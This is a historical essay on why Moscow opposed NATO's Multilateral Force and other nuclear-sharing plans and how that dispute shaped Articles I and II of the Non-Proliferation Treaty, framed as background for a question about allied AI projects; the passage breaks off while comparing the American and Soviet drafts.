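# Soviet opposition to allied nuclear sharing, Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the question of allied AI projects

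## What was nuclear sharing, and what was the Multilateral Force?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, bars states that have nuclear weapons from transferring the weapons, or control over them, to anyone else, and bars its other members from accepting either. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote these rules, Articles I and II, after a long dispute, because Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed West Germany to gain access to nuclear weapons through NATO, the Western military alliance. The final wording ruled out a nuclear force owned jointly by NATO members but left in place the existing arrangements for keeping American warheads at allied bases. A similar question may now arise over artificial intelligence. If several US allies, or a group of middle powers, pooled their money and computing power to build the most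 advanced AI systems, would their project obstruct a US-China agreement to limit AI, as the plans for a joint NATO force obstructed the NPT? The answer depends on what the allies of the 1960s already shared, what Washington proposed to add, and which of these Moscow could not accept.

### Why NATO came to rely on American warheads

Nuclear sharing is the general name for arrangements in which allies without nuclear weapons host US warheads, operate the aircraft or missiles that would deliver them, or help plan their use. It grew out of Western weakness in conventional forces. By 1951 the United States had concluded that the Soviet Union and its allies could overrun Western Europe with their armies alone, and Western planners saw nuclear weapons as the only counterweight, according to *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), a history by the then head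 of NATO's arms control section. The United States committed shorter-range nuclear weapons to the defence of Europe in July 1953, and the first arrived in September 1954. NATO's war plans soon assumed early and rapid nuclear use. In December 1955 the allied ministers decided to equip NATO forces with atomic weapons (NATO, *Final Communiqué*, 1955).

The arrangement depended on a promise that an American president would use these weapons to defend Europe. That promise became harder to believe in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and its new long-range rockets put American cities within reach. *Present at the Undoing*, a Wilson Center study of Dutch cabinet papers on the joint force, traces much of what followed to American efforts to make the promise credible again. The Soviet Union was also deploying large numbers of medium-range missiles aimed at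 Western Europe. France and West Germany began to discuss nuclear sharing, which pushed the United States to make its own offer.

NATO's heads of government took up that offer in Paris in December 1957. In their communiqué, *International Situation*, they announced that the alliance would establish stocks of nuclear warheads, "readily available for the defence of the Alliance in case of need". They also agreed to put intermediate-range ballistic missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior commander, who is always an American. The states directly concerned had to agree to any deployment and to the arrangements for use. By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads in Europe.

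### How a dual-key arrangement worked

Washington wanted the warheads close enough to the front to use quickly, but it did not want allies to possess them, and American law left it little choice on possession. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, kept nuclear weapons under US control until the president released them in war. Congress loosened the rules in 1958, but NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the treaty's history, explains that the change allowed only the transfer of weapons materials, design information and parts, and only to countries that had already "made substantial progress in the development of nuclear weapons". In practice, only Britain qualified. An ally starting from nothing, such as West Germany, could receive neither a finished warhead nor help in building one.

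The solution was the dual-key arrangement, in which an ally operates the delivery vehicle while the United States keeps the warhead. At an air base in an allied country, for example, the ally's air force flies the aircraft in peacetime, and American personnel store the warheads nearby with the host government's consent. The ally's crews train for the nuclear mission without the warheads. While preparing the 1957 offer, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, said the warheads would stay in American custody, as the law required, alongside allied units trained to use the weapons. The advocacy group ICAAD has put the record of this online.

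In a war, the president would decide whether to release the warheads to SACEUR. Only after their release could crews fit a warhead to an aircraft or missile and arm it. The allied commander also had to authorize the use of the delivery vehicle. The president could therefore prevent the weapon's use by keeping the warhead in store, and the ally could do so by keeping its aircraft on the ground.

Practice was looser than this in at least one case. NuclearPolicy101 cites a congressional investigation that found German aircraft fuelled, loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off at a moment's notice. Using the weapons still legally required the president's release, but the pilots were much closer to a usable weapon than the procedure implied. It's easy to see why neutral governments and the Soviet bloc doubted that American control was complete.

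The dual key gave an ally no influence over the rest of the American arsenal. A government could refuse to fly its own aircraft, and it could discuss nuclear matters with Washington bilaterally or in NATO's council and Military Committee. But it had no settled role in deciding which targets the plans covered or when NATO would use nuclear weapons. The allies agreed on general guidelines for use and consultation at Athens in 1962, but took several more years to agree on a permanent planning body.

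### West Germany's position

That gap mattered most to West Germany. In 1954, as part of the bargain that allowed his country to rearm and join NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised that it would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory. The pledge did not stop West Germany from acquiring a weapon made by someone else or from joining a partner's programme abroad. France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, was the most obvious partner. When Paris and Bonn signed a treaty of friendship in January 1963, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk suspected that it held a secret nuclear clause. The Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, told Rusk he did not believe there was one.

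Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the constraints on West Germany. The country lay on the dividing line between the blocs and depended on its allies for defence, and the allied troops on its soil limited what it could do alone. Other powers were so wary of a German bomb that a national nuclear programme was not a realistic option. The United States felt that it had to treat the West Germans well, for fear that resentment would turn them towards neutrality or towards recovering lost territory.

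Bonn wanted a share in nuclear forces, but it is less clear what it hoped to gain from one. At a White House meeting in February 1963, Kennedy asked why the Germans were looking for something new if they trusted the United States so much. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, answered that they wanted "first-class citizenship", and that taking part in a nuclear force was a symbol of it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said the Germans did not trust the British, French or Italians and were looking for an arrangement that would tie the United States to them permanently. He did not think control over firing was urgent for them. Rostow was an American official interpreting German motives, and his interpretation suited the policy he favoured.

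### The Multilateral Force

The United States proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a NATO nuclear missile force that several allies would own and crew together. The idea came from a report by Robert Bowie, a former head of policy planning, whose recollections are held at the National Security Archive in Washington. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's last Secretary of State, commissioned the report early in 1960 and presented the idea to the allied ministers on 16 December. His statement, in the State Department's *Airgram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting* (1960), called for a force with "multilateral ownership, financing and control", and with mixed crews as far as NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe found them workable.

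Under the offer, the United States would first commit five Polaris submarines to NATO before the end of 1963, carrying 80 missiles in total according to *North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1961), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. The submarines would operate under existing procedures until the joint force existed, so the control arrangements would not change, as a minister told the House of Lords four days later (Hansard, 1960). The other allies would then contribute about 100 missiles, bought from the United States and preferably based at sea. The warheads for the Polaris missiles would stay in American custody.

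Herter left open the hardest question, how the allies would decide to use the weapons, and said only that they would have to develop "a suitable formula to govern decision on use". In the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council*, an official also complained that the paper did not explain what "multilateral financing" meant, and Eisenhower replied that they would still have to work it out. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting*, the allied foreign ministers welcomed the proposals, especially the five submarines, but all of them remarked on the complexity of the joint force.

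Kennedy's administration kept and refined the idea. The State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council* specified that each vessel must have a crew of mixed nationality, as must the handling of its missiles, so a German ship in a NATO fleet would not qualify. A force at sea would avoid quarrels over which country hosted the missiles and draw fire away from allied towns.

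The proposal became urgent unexpectedly in December 1962, when Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he was cancelling Skybolt, an American air-launched missile that Britain had counted on to keep its bombers useful. At Nassau, in the Bahamas, he offered Polaris missiles instead. The agreement, published by the American Presidency Project as *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, contains two ideas that later discussion often confused. Paragraph 6 dealt with existing forces, such as British bombers and some American strategic weapons. Their owners would assign them to NATO and aim them according to NATO plans, but would continue to own and crew them. Paragraph 7 committed the two governments to their best efforts towards a "multilateral NATO nuclear force". Britain would build its own submarines and warheads, make them available to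 NATO, and keep the right to use them alone where "supreme national interests" were at stake. An ally without nuclear weapons could not have claimed this right, because it would have had no warheads of its own.

Officials still leaned towards submarines after Nassau. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, told Adenauer so, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, but conceded that surface ships would be cheaper and easier to crew jointly. By late February 1963, when Livingston Merchant, a veteran diplomat, left to promote the force in European capitals, his instructions clearly favoured surface ships. Their crews would be ready sooner, and European yards could build them, whereas submarines had to be built in American yards. Some officials had also worried that foreign crews on a nuclear submarine would learn American reactor secrets, although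 the CIA director, John McCone, doubted the danger was significant, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*.

Merchant's working estimate was $1.8 billion for eight submarines and a little more for 25 surface ships, yet he too listed cost among the arguments for ships. The cost per missile may explain this. Eight submarines of the type offered in 1960 would have carried 128 missiles, at about $14 million per missile, while 25 ships with eight missiles each would have carried 200, at a little over $9 million per missile.

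The design Merchant took to Europe had about 25 ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. According to *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, they would probably be redesigned cargo ships owned by NATO or by a consortium of the contributing countries. Time magazine's *Multibafflement* (1963) put the cost at $500 million a year, of which West Germany had agreed to pay 40 per cent, or about $200 million.

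*National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* (Bundy, 1963) informed the Secretary of Defense in July 1963 that Kennedy wanted a study of an experimental ship with a mixed-nationality crew, to find out whether the idea could work. Rusk's *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* later listed the Germans, Greeks, Turks, Italians and British as willing to join a trial aboard an American destroyer, with the Dutch undecided and the Belgians unwilling. The Dutch then joined. On the ship, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, sailors slept by working division rather than nationality, and the captain handled discipline together with the senior officer from the offender's country, according to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*. The trial showed that a mixed crew could run a warship, but it could not test how several governments would decide to fire a nuclear missile.

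### Who could fire, and who could refuse

Kennedy did not want to give up the American veto. At the February 1963 meeting he wondered whether the force could have any real attraction for Europeans if he kept it, and he thought the Germans might lose interest once they saw "how little they were getting for their money". To address this, Merchant favored a rule of unanimity, under which the force could fire only if every participating government consented, giving each a veto. Rusk made clear to the Dutch that the power to use the weapons would remain with the American president.

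Under these terms an ally could block the launch of the force's 200 missiles, but it could not order a launch or restrain the far larger American arsenal outside the force. Compared with the dual key, the ally gained part-ownership of the missiles, a place on the ships, and a vote on the use of weapons based outside its own territory. This gain was small, and much of its value lay in the possibility that the voting rule might change. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, remarked at the same meeting that it was hard to imagine the Europeans still being willing to leave everything in American hands in ten years' time. A later change to majority voting would have given the allies a share in the decision to fire, and the Soviet ambassador would raise this possibility.

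### The case for the force

Supporters of the MLF presented it as a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told Kennedy in February 1963 that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years, and a month later Kennedy spoke publicly of as many as 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. Herter had already argued that new national forces would divide the alliance, duplicate effort and make allies compete with one another. A joint force would give West Germany a voice and, as Alberque explains the reasoning, rule out an independent German deterrent by binding the country to NATO under American leadership. Jean Monnet, a founder of the European Community, saw an arrangement of this kind as the only alternative to a German bomb.

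This argument for the MLF depends on how likely a German bomb was. If Lahti is right that West Germany had no feasible path to one alone, the MLF was meant to prevent something that other pressures already made improbable. Its supporters could still answer that the danger was a joint project with France or a gradual souring of German opinion, and that either was worth preventing even if unlikely. Opponents inside the alliance thought the MLF might increase German interest in nuclear weapons. Marga Klompé, a minister in the Dutch cabinet, objected that it would simply give the Germans access to them.

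The military case for the Multilateral Force was weak. The Dutch defence minister called it "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", since the allies already had more nuclear weapons than they could use and needed the money for conventional arms. A paper from the Dutch foreign ministry, which was friendlier to the idea, listed six advantages, all political. *Time* called the plan a "massive placebo". Its main purpose does seem to have been to change how allies felt about their position, though that was not a trivial aim.

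### Hardware and software

Officials came to call joint ownership of nuclear forces the "hardware" solution to the allies' demand for a say. The MLF was hardware, and so was the jointly owned part of the British counter-proposal, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. "Software" meant a share in information, consultation and planning, without any change in ownership. An ally would learn what weapons existed, what their targets were and how the United States expected to use them, and could dispute any of it.

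The software idea was present almost from the start. A US planning note written just after Nassau, now in the National Security Archive, acknowledged that it would be hard to make contributing worthwhile for non-nuclear allies who could not have a finger on the trigger, and suggested that a part in choosing targets might persuade them. It also mentioned a possible change in US law, once the political climate allowed. In February 1963 Kennedy sketched an alternative to the joint fleet, with British and American forces assigned to NATO, an executive committee of allies, and access to the US Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha.

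At the end of May 1965 McNamara proposed a select committee of NATO defence ministers on nuclear consultation. One of its working groups, made up of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey, met in Washington the following February to discuss the Soviet nuclear threat, the forces available and the likely results of a nuclear war. This working group led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO created in December 1966. Consultation, the "software" approach, needed no new ships, no vote in Congress and no transfer of nuclear weapons. But Washington did not yet present it as a substitute for joint ownership, and in February 1966 the State Department was telling the Pentagon to proceed "without prejudice to the hardware solution".

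## Why did Moscow object, and to what exactly?

Soviet diplomats opposed the hardware solution from the start, and in 1965 they attacked the software solution too. Their only public complaint was that both would put nuclear weapons within West Germany's reach, but they had several motives. They remembered the German invasion, feared that a joint force would be the first step to a German bomb, and hoped to split NATO. Poland, and to a lesser degree East Germany, also pressed them not to give way. These motives did not all call for the same treaty. A text that kept the weapons under American control could satisfy a government that feared only a German bomb, but stopping the Multilateral Force required an explicit ban. In the autumn of 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was ready to settle for the weaker text.

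### The German danger

Herter presented the MLF in 1960, only fifteen years after the end of a war in which Germany had invaded and devastated the Soviet Union. Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, a Russian history of the talks, describes West German access to nuclear weapons as unacceptable to Moscow so soon after the war. It cites a 1965 article in a Soviet law journal that compared the MLF to the appeasement of German militarism in the late 1930s. Soviet officials habitually called West German leaders "revanchists", meaning that they wanted to recover what Germany had lost in 1945. The charge had some basis, since Bonn still did not recognise East Germany or Poland's new western border.

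Selezneva also quotes Franz Josef Strauss, a West German defence minister, who called nuclear weapons "the symbol, the characteristic feature and decisive criterion of sovereignty". Her source is a statement by TASS, the Soviet news agency, which had a strong incentive to pick his most alarming words.

The mixed crews added to Soviet concern because West German sailors would serve beside the missiles, which Soviet officials counted as access. Alberque cites two Soviet notes to Washington, of 8 April 1963 and 11 July 1964, as evidence that Soviet leaders saw mixed crews as a step towards an independent West German force. On 16 July 1964 the Soviet delegation repeated its case at the Geneva disarmament conference and asked for the second note to be circulated. According to *North Atlantic Council meetings on Non-Profileration 1964/1965*, a set of extracts from NATO's records, the American representative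 answered that the MLF was a partial deterrent to the huge Soviet force threatening Western towns, and that it was compatible with a ban on spreading nuclear weapons.

Moscow also had to consider its own alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe, the Warsaw Pact. It gave its allies no access to nuclear weapons and no part in planning their use, and Selezneva writes that it wanted the same rule in NATO. A joint force in NATO would have given Moscow's allies grounds to ask for one of their own, and Albania did so publicly in February 1965. Some of Kennedy's advisers had speculated that the Soviet Union might nonetheless tolerate the MLF because it could then set up something similar in the Warsaw Pact.

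### The argument about majority voting

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, gave the most precise version of the Soviet objection. On 12 April 1963 the United States gave the Soviet side a short draft agreement. Under it, nuclear states would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, directly or through a military alliance, into the "national control" of states without them. The word "national" left room for the MLF, because no single ally would control it. An accompanying document stated that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would both keep the right to create such a force.

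According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*, Rusk opened by arguing that no nuclear power could want another to emerge. Dobrynin was willing to accept NATO's existing arrangements, but he considered multilateral crews a new and dangerous step and recalled the limits that the 1954 agreements had placed on German armament. Alberque relates that Dobrynin then predicted West Germany would begin by pressing for the force to decide by majority vote instead of unanimity, which would end the American veto.

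The force would start under the unanimity rule, with an American veto. West Germany would then argue that an ally paying so much of the cost deserved a real say, and the participants would agree to decide by majority. After that, the others could outvote the United States, and a majority that included West Germany could order a launch. West Germany would share the power to fire nuclear weapons without building a bomb or taking one under its national control.

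The argument is weak in one respect, because under Washington's offer Dobrynin's second step would have needed the consent of a future president, and very probably of Congress. The participants had not agreed on a voting rule, but Merchant was promoting unanimity, under which the United States could presumably have blocked any change to the rule. The warheads would also have stayed in American custody, as American law required. Selezneva adds that coded switches on the missiles would have left the decision to fire with the president alone, however the allies voted.

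American officials had not ruled out that possibility, however. In his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Rusk wrote that the United States would insist that nobody could use the force's weapons "on the basis of a national decision alone". That safeguard would prevent Bonn from ordering a launch by itself but would allow a majority of allies to order one. Bundy, too, had doubted that the Europeans would leave everything in American hands for another ten years. Dobrynin was wrong if he meant that West Germany could remove the veto by itself, but his argument was close to what senior Americans were telling one another about what the allies would eventually ask for.

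### Khrushchev's offer of October 1963

Soviet officials disliked the MLF, but by the spring of 1963 they were no longer willing to lose a treaty over it. The *Undated, untitled memorandum on Soviet-US Negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which its archivists date to about May 1963, describes their main goal as denying West Germany control of nuclear weapons. To achieve this, they were prepared to sign a treaty that did not explicitly ban a joint force.

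Khrushchev had reason to hurry because his quarrel with Beijing had become an open split and the Chinese were working on a bomb. *The Warsaw Pact and Nuclear Nonproliferation 1963-1965* (Selvage 2001), which is based on Polish and East German archives, argues that he would have conceded West German access to nuclear weapons through NATO in return for a treaty that put pressure on China to stop. He also hoped for better relations with Bonn, which would free him to deal with the Chinese.

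On 2 October 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Warsaw, Averkii Aristov, delivered a paper on the talks to Władysław Gomułka, the Polish communist leader. In it, published as *Memorandum by Ambassador Aristov* (1963), the Soviet government said it was ready to sign an agreement that did not prohibit multilateral forces in NATO outright. In exchange the Americans would have to promise, in the treaty or in some other form, never to let West Germany be in charge of nuclear weapons. Moscow expected China, and probably France, to stay out, but still thought the agreement worth having.

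Alberque interprets this as a decision not to oppose NATO's nuclear sharing so long as the treaty constrained West Germany. The Soviet position was a little tougher, because Khrushchev was separating the treaty from the campaign against the MLF and meant to continue the campaign. Moscow told the Poles that it would keep fighting the plans for a joint force, and do so "from a more advantageous position" once West Germany had signed. It also wanted a right of withdrawal, so that it could respond if the Americans gave the West Germans nuclear weapons after all.

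Gomułka did not accept the separation. He wrote beside the passage on withdrawal that if Moscow prohibited the joint force now, it would not need to reserve the right to tear up the treaty. He convened his politburo the same day, and it unanimously rejected the Soviet plan. He then telephoned Khrushchev to ask for a meeting of the Warsaw Pact leaders and said a letter would follow. Khrushchev asked what the letter was about and, when told China and Germany, snapped that Gomułka should send it to the Chinese. Gomułka answered that Moscow would not like it if the letter ended up in Beijing. Selvage takes this exchange from Gomułka's own recollections in 1972, which may favor him.

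### Gomułka's letter

On 8 October, in the *Letter from Gomulka to Khrushchev, Marked 'Final Version'* (1963), Gomułka argued that a joint missile force would spread nuclear weapons even if the United States kept a veto and alone could decide on their use, because it would be the allies' first step towards national control. This argument did not depend on Dobrynin's prediction about voting. Gomułka cited press reports that West Germany would pay 40 per cent of the costs, the same share as the United States, and concluded that it was buying a say in American policy, including how the Americans used their veto. No rule about who could fire the missiles would have met this objection, because West Germany's political influence would grow under any rule.

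He also objected that the treaty did not mention joint forces. If the socialist states signed it while NATO was organising such a force, he argued, they would be silently consenting to that force. He asked how they could go on opposing it after that, and how they would explain their signatures at home. He called signing now and withdrawing later "the worst possible way out".

Gomułka was also thinking about how to damage NATO. He argued that only the United States and West Germany really wanted the MLF, that France resented American leadership, and that Britain would lose its special position in Washington. He thought Soviet policy should widen these quarrels, since "everything that contributes to the weakening and decay of NATO" served the socialist states. He conceded that they probably could not stop the MLF.

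In the second half of the letter, which he presented as his personal view, Gomułka went further and argued that Moscow should not sign any non-proliferation treaty without consulting China, even if the Americans agreed to ban joint forces in the text. He believed that the West wanted the treaty in order to complete the break between Moscow and Beijing. His politburo had already suggested that the Soviet Union answer an MLF by forming a joint nuclear force with China. He plainly feared West Germany, but his fear of a divided communist camp carried at least as much weight in the letter.

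### East Berlin and Washington

Khrushchev sent his deputy foreign minister, Vasilii Kuznetsov, to Warsaw, where he failed to change Gomułka's mind. Kuznetsov went on to East Berlin. Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, agreed with the Soviet approach and accepted that Moscow could achieve nothing more for the moment, although his state had the most to fear from a stronger West Germany. He did complain about publicity. Western news agencies were already reporting that the Soviet Union had stopped resisting the MLF. When Kuznetsov assured him that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had been firm in the talks, Ulbricht replied that his party knew it "but the world does not know it". He wanted to win support inside West Germany for recognition of his state, and a Soviet retreat over the MLF would make that harder.

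The East German record of the meeting, which Selvage translates, also includes details that the Poles did not find in their paper. Kuznetsov presented a Soviet counter-proposal that went beyond the American draft. It would ban the transfer of possession as well as national control, and forbid giving control of nuclear weapons to a military unit or individual serviceman in an alliance's unified forces. Mixed crews would have found it hard to operate nuclear missiles under such a clause. Kuznetsov claimed that the proposal would make a joint force "more difficult, if not impossible", but he was selling the plan to nervous allies and may have exaggerated. If Moscow had held to this wording, though, Khrushchev would have conceded less than it looked from Warsaw, because he would have given up a ban on the MLF by name but kept language that restricted it in practice.

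Gromyko then raised the subject in Washington. Moscow later told its allies that he had warned Kennedy and Rusk of "dire consequences" if West Germany gained access to nuclear weapons. The Americans replied that the MLF was meant to keep the Germans from building their own or getting them from France. Gromyko asked whether they could agree that the force would never come into being. Selvage interprets this as an offer to sign a treaty without a ban if Washington privately promised to drop the MLF eventually. The Americans refused. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*, Rusk had already told Dobrynin that NATO's discussion of the MLF should not get in the way of a prompt agreement. He too wanted to keep the treaty and the MLF separate, but without giving up the MLF.

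Gomułka read the Soviet account and wrote in the margin, "Who is Kennedy trying to fool -- Bonn or us?" He noticed that Gromyko had offered to sign without an explicit prohibition, despite Poland's protest.

Historians differ on who stopped the deal. *If one tightens the screw to the limit*, a Wilson Center essay on later Soviet talks with Romania, attributes its failure to East German and Polish objections. The East German half is doubtful, given what Ulbricht told Kuznetsov. The Polish half is plausible but incomplete. Gomułka's protest made the Soviet position sound tougher, yet Gromyko kept looking for a compromise, and the Americans refused the one he offered. They still remembered it in 1965, when Bundy suggested that Moscow might return to its 1963 position and sign a treaty on roughly American terms, intending to withdraw if an MLF ever came into existence.

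The Poles do not seem to have persuaded Khrushchev. When he met Gomułka secretly in January 1964, he appeared to accept the American argument that the MLF would discourage West Germany and others from making their own nuclear weapons. The meeting ended in a quarrel, mainly over Khrushchev's plans for an understanding with Bonn.

### A harder line after Khrushchev

In July 1964 Khrushchev sent his son-in-law Alexei Adzhubei, a newspaper editor who talked freely when he drank, to West Germany to prepare for a visit. Over beer, Adzhubei told Strauss that the Soviet Union would "just as soon give you Germans a hundred hydrogen bombs" and let them deal with the Chinese. He was joking, and the remark is not evidence of Soviet policy. But Polish intelligence had recorded some of his conversations, and Gomułka protested to Moscow. Khrushchev's rivals, who were already plotting against him, used the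 trip in their case for removing him, which they did on 14 October. Selvage thinks the trip played a larger part in Khrushchev's fall than historians had supposed, though there were also many domestic complaints against him.

Two days later China exploded its first nuclear device. A treaty could no longer keep China from the bomb, so Moscow had less reason to make concessions over the MLF to get a treaty. Gomułka dropped the objection he had raised on China's behalf, because Beijing could no longer claim that the treaty was aimed at it. Around the same time Ludwig Erhard, Adenauer's successor as West German chancellor, suggested in an interview that Bonn and Washington might set up a nuclear force by themselves if the other allies would not join. He retracted the remark, but it closely matched Soviet warnings about a German-American nuclear partnership.

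Leonid Brezhnev, the new party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the new premier, made the end of the MLF a condition of the treaty, which Khrushchev had avoided doing. On 15 November the Soviet government declared through TASS that the MLF and the treaty were incompatible. On 5 December Gromyko told Rusk in New York that the Soviet Union would regard the creation of an MLF "in whatever form", with access for West Germany, as a hostile act. Two days later, at the United Nations, he warned the West Germans that the force would further delay the reunification of their country. Kosygin wrote to Johnson on 1 February 1965 that Moscow could only see West German access, in whatever form, as a step against its own security and that of its allies. The repeated phrase mattered because Britain had by then proposed the Atlantic Nuclear Force, and Moscow did not want a new name to get round its objection.

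Warsaw Pact leaders met in January 1965 to agree on a common position. The East Germans had drafted a non-proliferation treaty for the meeting under close Soviet supervision. Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told them to emphasise "the inseparable link" between joint forces and proliferation. He also told them to be less propagandistic, and not to exaggerate Bonn's role or claim that an MLF would end all progress on disarmament. At the meeting, Gomułka called the MLF a synonym for proliferation. He asked whether it was not proliferation to train German units to handle nuclear weapons, put them under American command and give them a fleet of 25 ships.

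Only Romania refused to approve the draft treaty. Its leaders wanted to consult China first, and they used the alliance's unanimity rule to block the draft. The final communiqué still stated that a multilateral force "no matter in what form" would be a proliferation of nuclear weapons, which was the point the Poles and East Germans cared about most. Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would present its own treaty draft at the United Nations.

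### Consultation, and how much of the objection was sincere

In 1965 McNamara proposed a select committee of defence ministers, which involved no ships, mixed crews or transfer of warheads. Soviet diplomats attacked the proposal at once in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. They claimed that it would let West Germany "have a hand in working out the strategy" for using nuclear weapons and take part in controlling them. Dobrynin had worried about a similar danger in 1963, that consultation, alongside a joint force, would lead towards German ownership of nuclear weapons. With the joint force in decline, that danger was more remote.

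Alberque reports that American policymakers were unsure whether Moscow was genuinely alarmed or only trying to divide NATO. The question came up often, including at a meeting of senior arms control officials in July 1965. Policymakers had little evidence beyond what Soviet diplomats chose to tell them.

The Polish and East German papers allow a better judgement, because they record what Soviet officials told their own allies. In private, these officials described West Germany much as they did in public, and they said their main goal was to deny Bonn nuclear weapons. This is not conclusive, because they had to persuade their allies too. Moscow's negotiating offers are stronger evidence. In 1963 it offered to leave out an explicit ban on the MLF, but it did not offer to let West Germany control a weapon. Moscow seems to have worried little about the joint fleet's military value. In October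 1964 János Kádár, the Hungarian leader, apparently repeating the Soviet view, assured Gomułka that Soviet nuclear forces could counter both the American arsenal and any joint NATO force.

Moscow also wanted to divide NATO. In March 1967, after Washington and Moscow had agreed on the treaty's central wording, Brezhnev told the Romanian leaders that it was "mainly directed against" West Germany and the NATO countries. He hoped it would contribute to "shattering the NATO bloc" as early as 1969, when members could first leave the alliance. But he was trying to win over an ally that thought the treaty too kind to the Americans, so he had good reason to exaggerate the harm it would do them. In the same conversations, the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, demanded a treaty that restrained American nuclear power. Kosygin asked where such conditions would stop, and gave the closing of foreign military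 bases as an example of going too far. The American warheads in West Germany were kept at such bases, so a Soviet government intent above all on breaking NATO's nuclear arrangements would have had strong reason to demand their closure.

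## How did the American and Soviet drafts differ?

The United States tabled a full draft treaty on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union tabled its own on 24 September. Both drafts barred West Germany from building a nuclear weapon or being given one, but they differed on joint nuclear forces. The American draft let an ally own part of such a force, help to crew it and vote on its use, so long as a nuclear power could stop the launch. The Soviet draft barred allies from any share in a nuclear weapon, regardless of who held the veto.

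### "National control"

The American text barred nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state without them, directly or through a military alliance. It also barred any other step that would raise the "total number of States and other organizations having independent power to use nuclear weapons". Non-nuclear states would make matching promises. The word "national" had been in the American proposal since April 1963 and still left room for the Multilateral Force (MLF). The clause on the total number of states and organizations was new and came out of a quarrel with Britain.

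Britain and the United States disagreed over what Washington called the European option, under which a future united Europe might take over British or French nuclear forces and decide on their use without a veto by an existing nuclear power. A British draft treaty would have ruled this out by banning transfer to any "association of states". The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which did most of the American negotiating, describes the dispute in a once-secret history of its work under Johnson. On 16 July 1965 the American ambassador in London warned that the two governments were on a "collision course". The next day Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, drafted the counting clause to get around the dispute.

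The clause barred any increase in the number of states or organizations that could use nuclear weapons independently. In 1965 there were five: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. An MLF with an American veto would have left the total at five, because the force could not have fired without Washington's consent. If its members had later switched to majority voting while the United States kept its own arsenal, the force would have become a prohibited sixth holder. But if Britain had merged all its weapons into a European force, that force would have replaced Britain in the count, and the clause would have allowed it to decide by majority, with West Germany voting.

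The draft therefore partly addressed Dobrynin's prediction that West Germany would press for majority voting. Adopting majority voting in an ordinary MLF would now have broken the treaty. Only the European option remained, and the State Department thought it a limited one because France would not take part and London and Washington would decide the future of any such force. Moscow found this less reassuring because it had no say in either government's decisions.

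Lord Chalfont, the British minister for disarmament, proposed wording that would have ruled out a European nuclear force that decided by majority. It prohibited any action that would give an independent power to use nuclear weapons to a state or organisation "not now possessing it". Such a force would have been a new holder of that power, and so illegal, even if Britain had given up its own weapons to create it. The Americans refused this version, while the West Germans found the American one satisfactory. Britain let the American text go forward, and United Nations records list Britain, with Canada and Italy, as a supporter. But Chalfont told the Geneva committee that Britain opposed the European option and did not intend to merge its nuclear forces with those of its allies.

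William Foster, the agency's director, had wanted a vaguer treaty. In July he proposed a text that avoided the words "possession", "control" and "transfer" and neither allowed nor prohibited a joint force. He argued that the Soviet Union would never accept a treaty that left it without a means of opposing the MLF. The State Department wanted the treaty to be explicit about a joint force, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to remain free to share weapons internationally. They prevailed, and the Soviet Union objected, as Foster had predicted. In Geneva, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, attacked the American draft for "legalizing" the MLF and demanded a ban on "indirect access" to nuclear weapons.

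### "The right to participate"

According to *U.S.S.R. Draft Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1965), reprinted in *International Legal Materials*, the Soviet government sent its own draft to the president of the UN General Assembly and asked for a debate on the subject. The draft barred nuclear states from transferring weapons to the ownership or control of non-nuclear states or groups of them, and from granting such states "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". It did not narrow the ban with a qualifier such as "national".

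A separate paragraph of the Soviet draft would have barred nuclear states from handing nuclear weapons, or control over their "emplacement and use", to the troops of a non-nuclear state, "even if such units or personnel are under the command of a military alliance". Kuznetsov had described a similar clause to the East Germans in October 1963.

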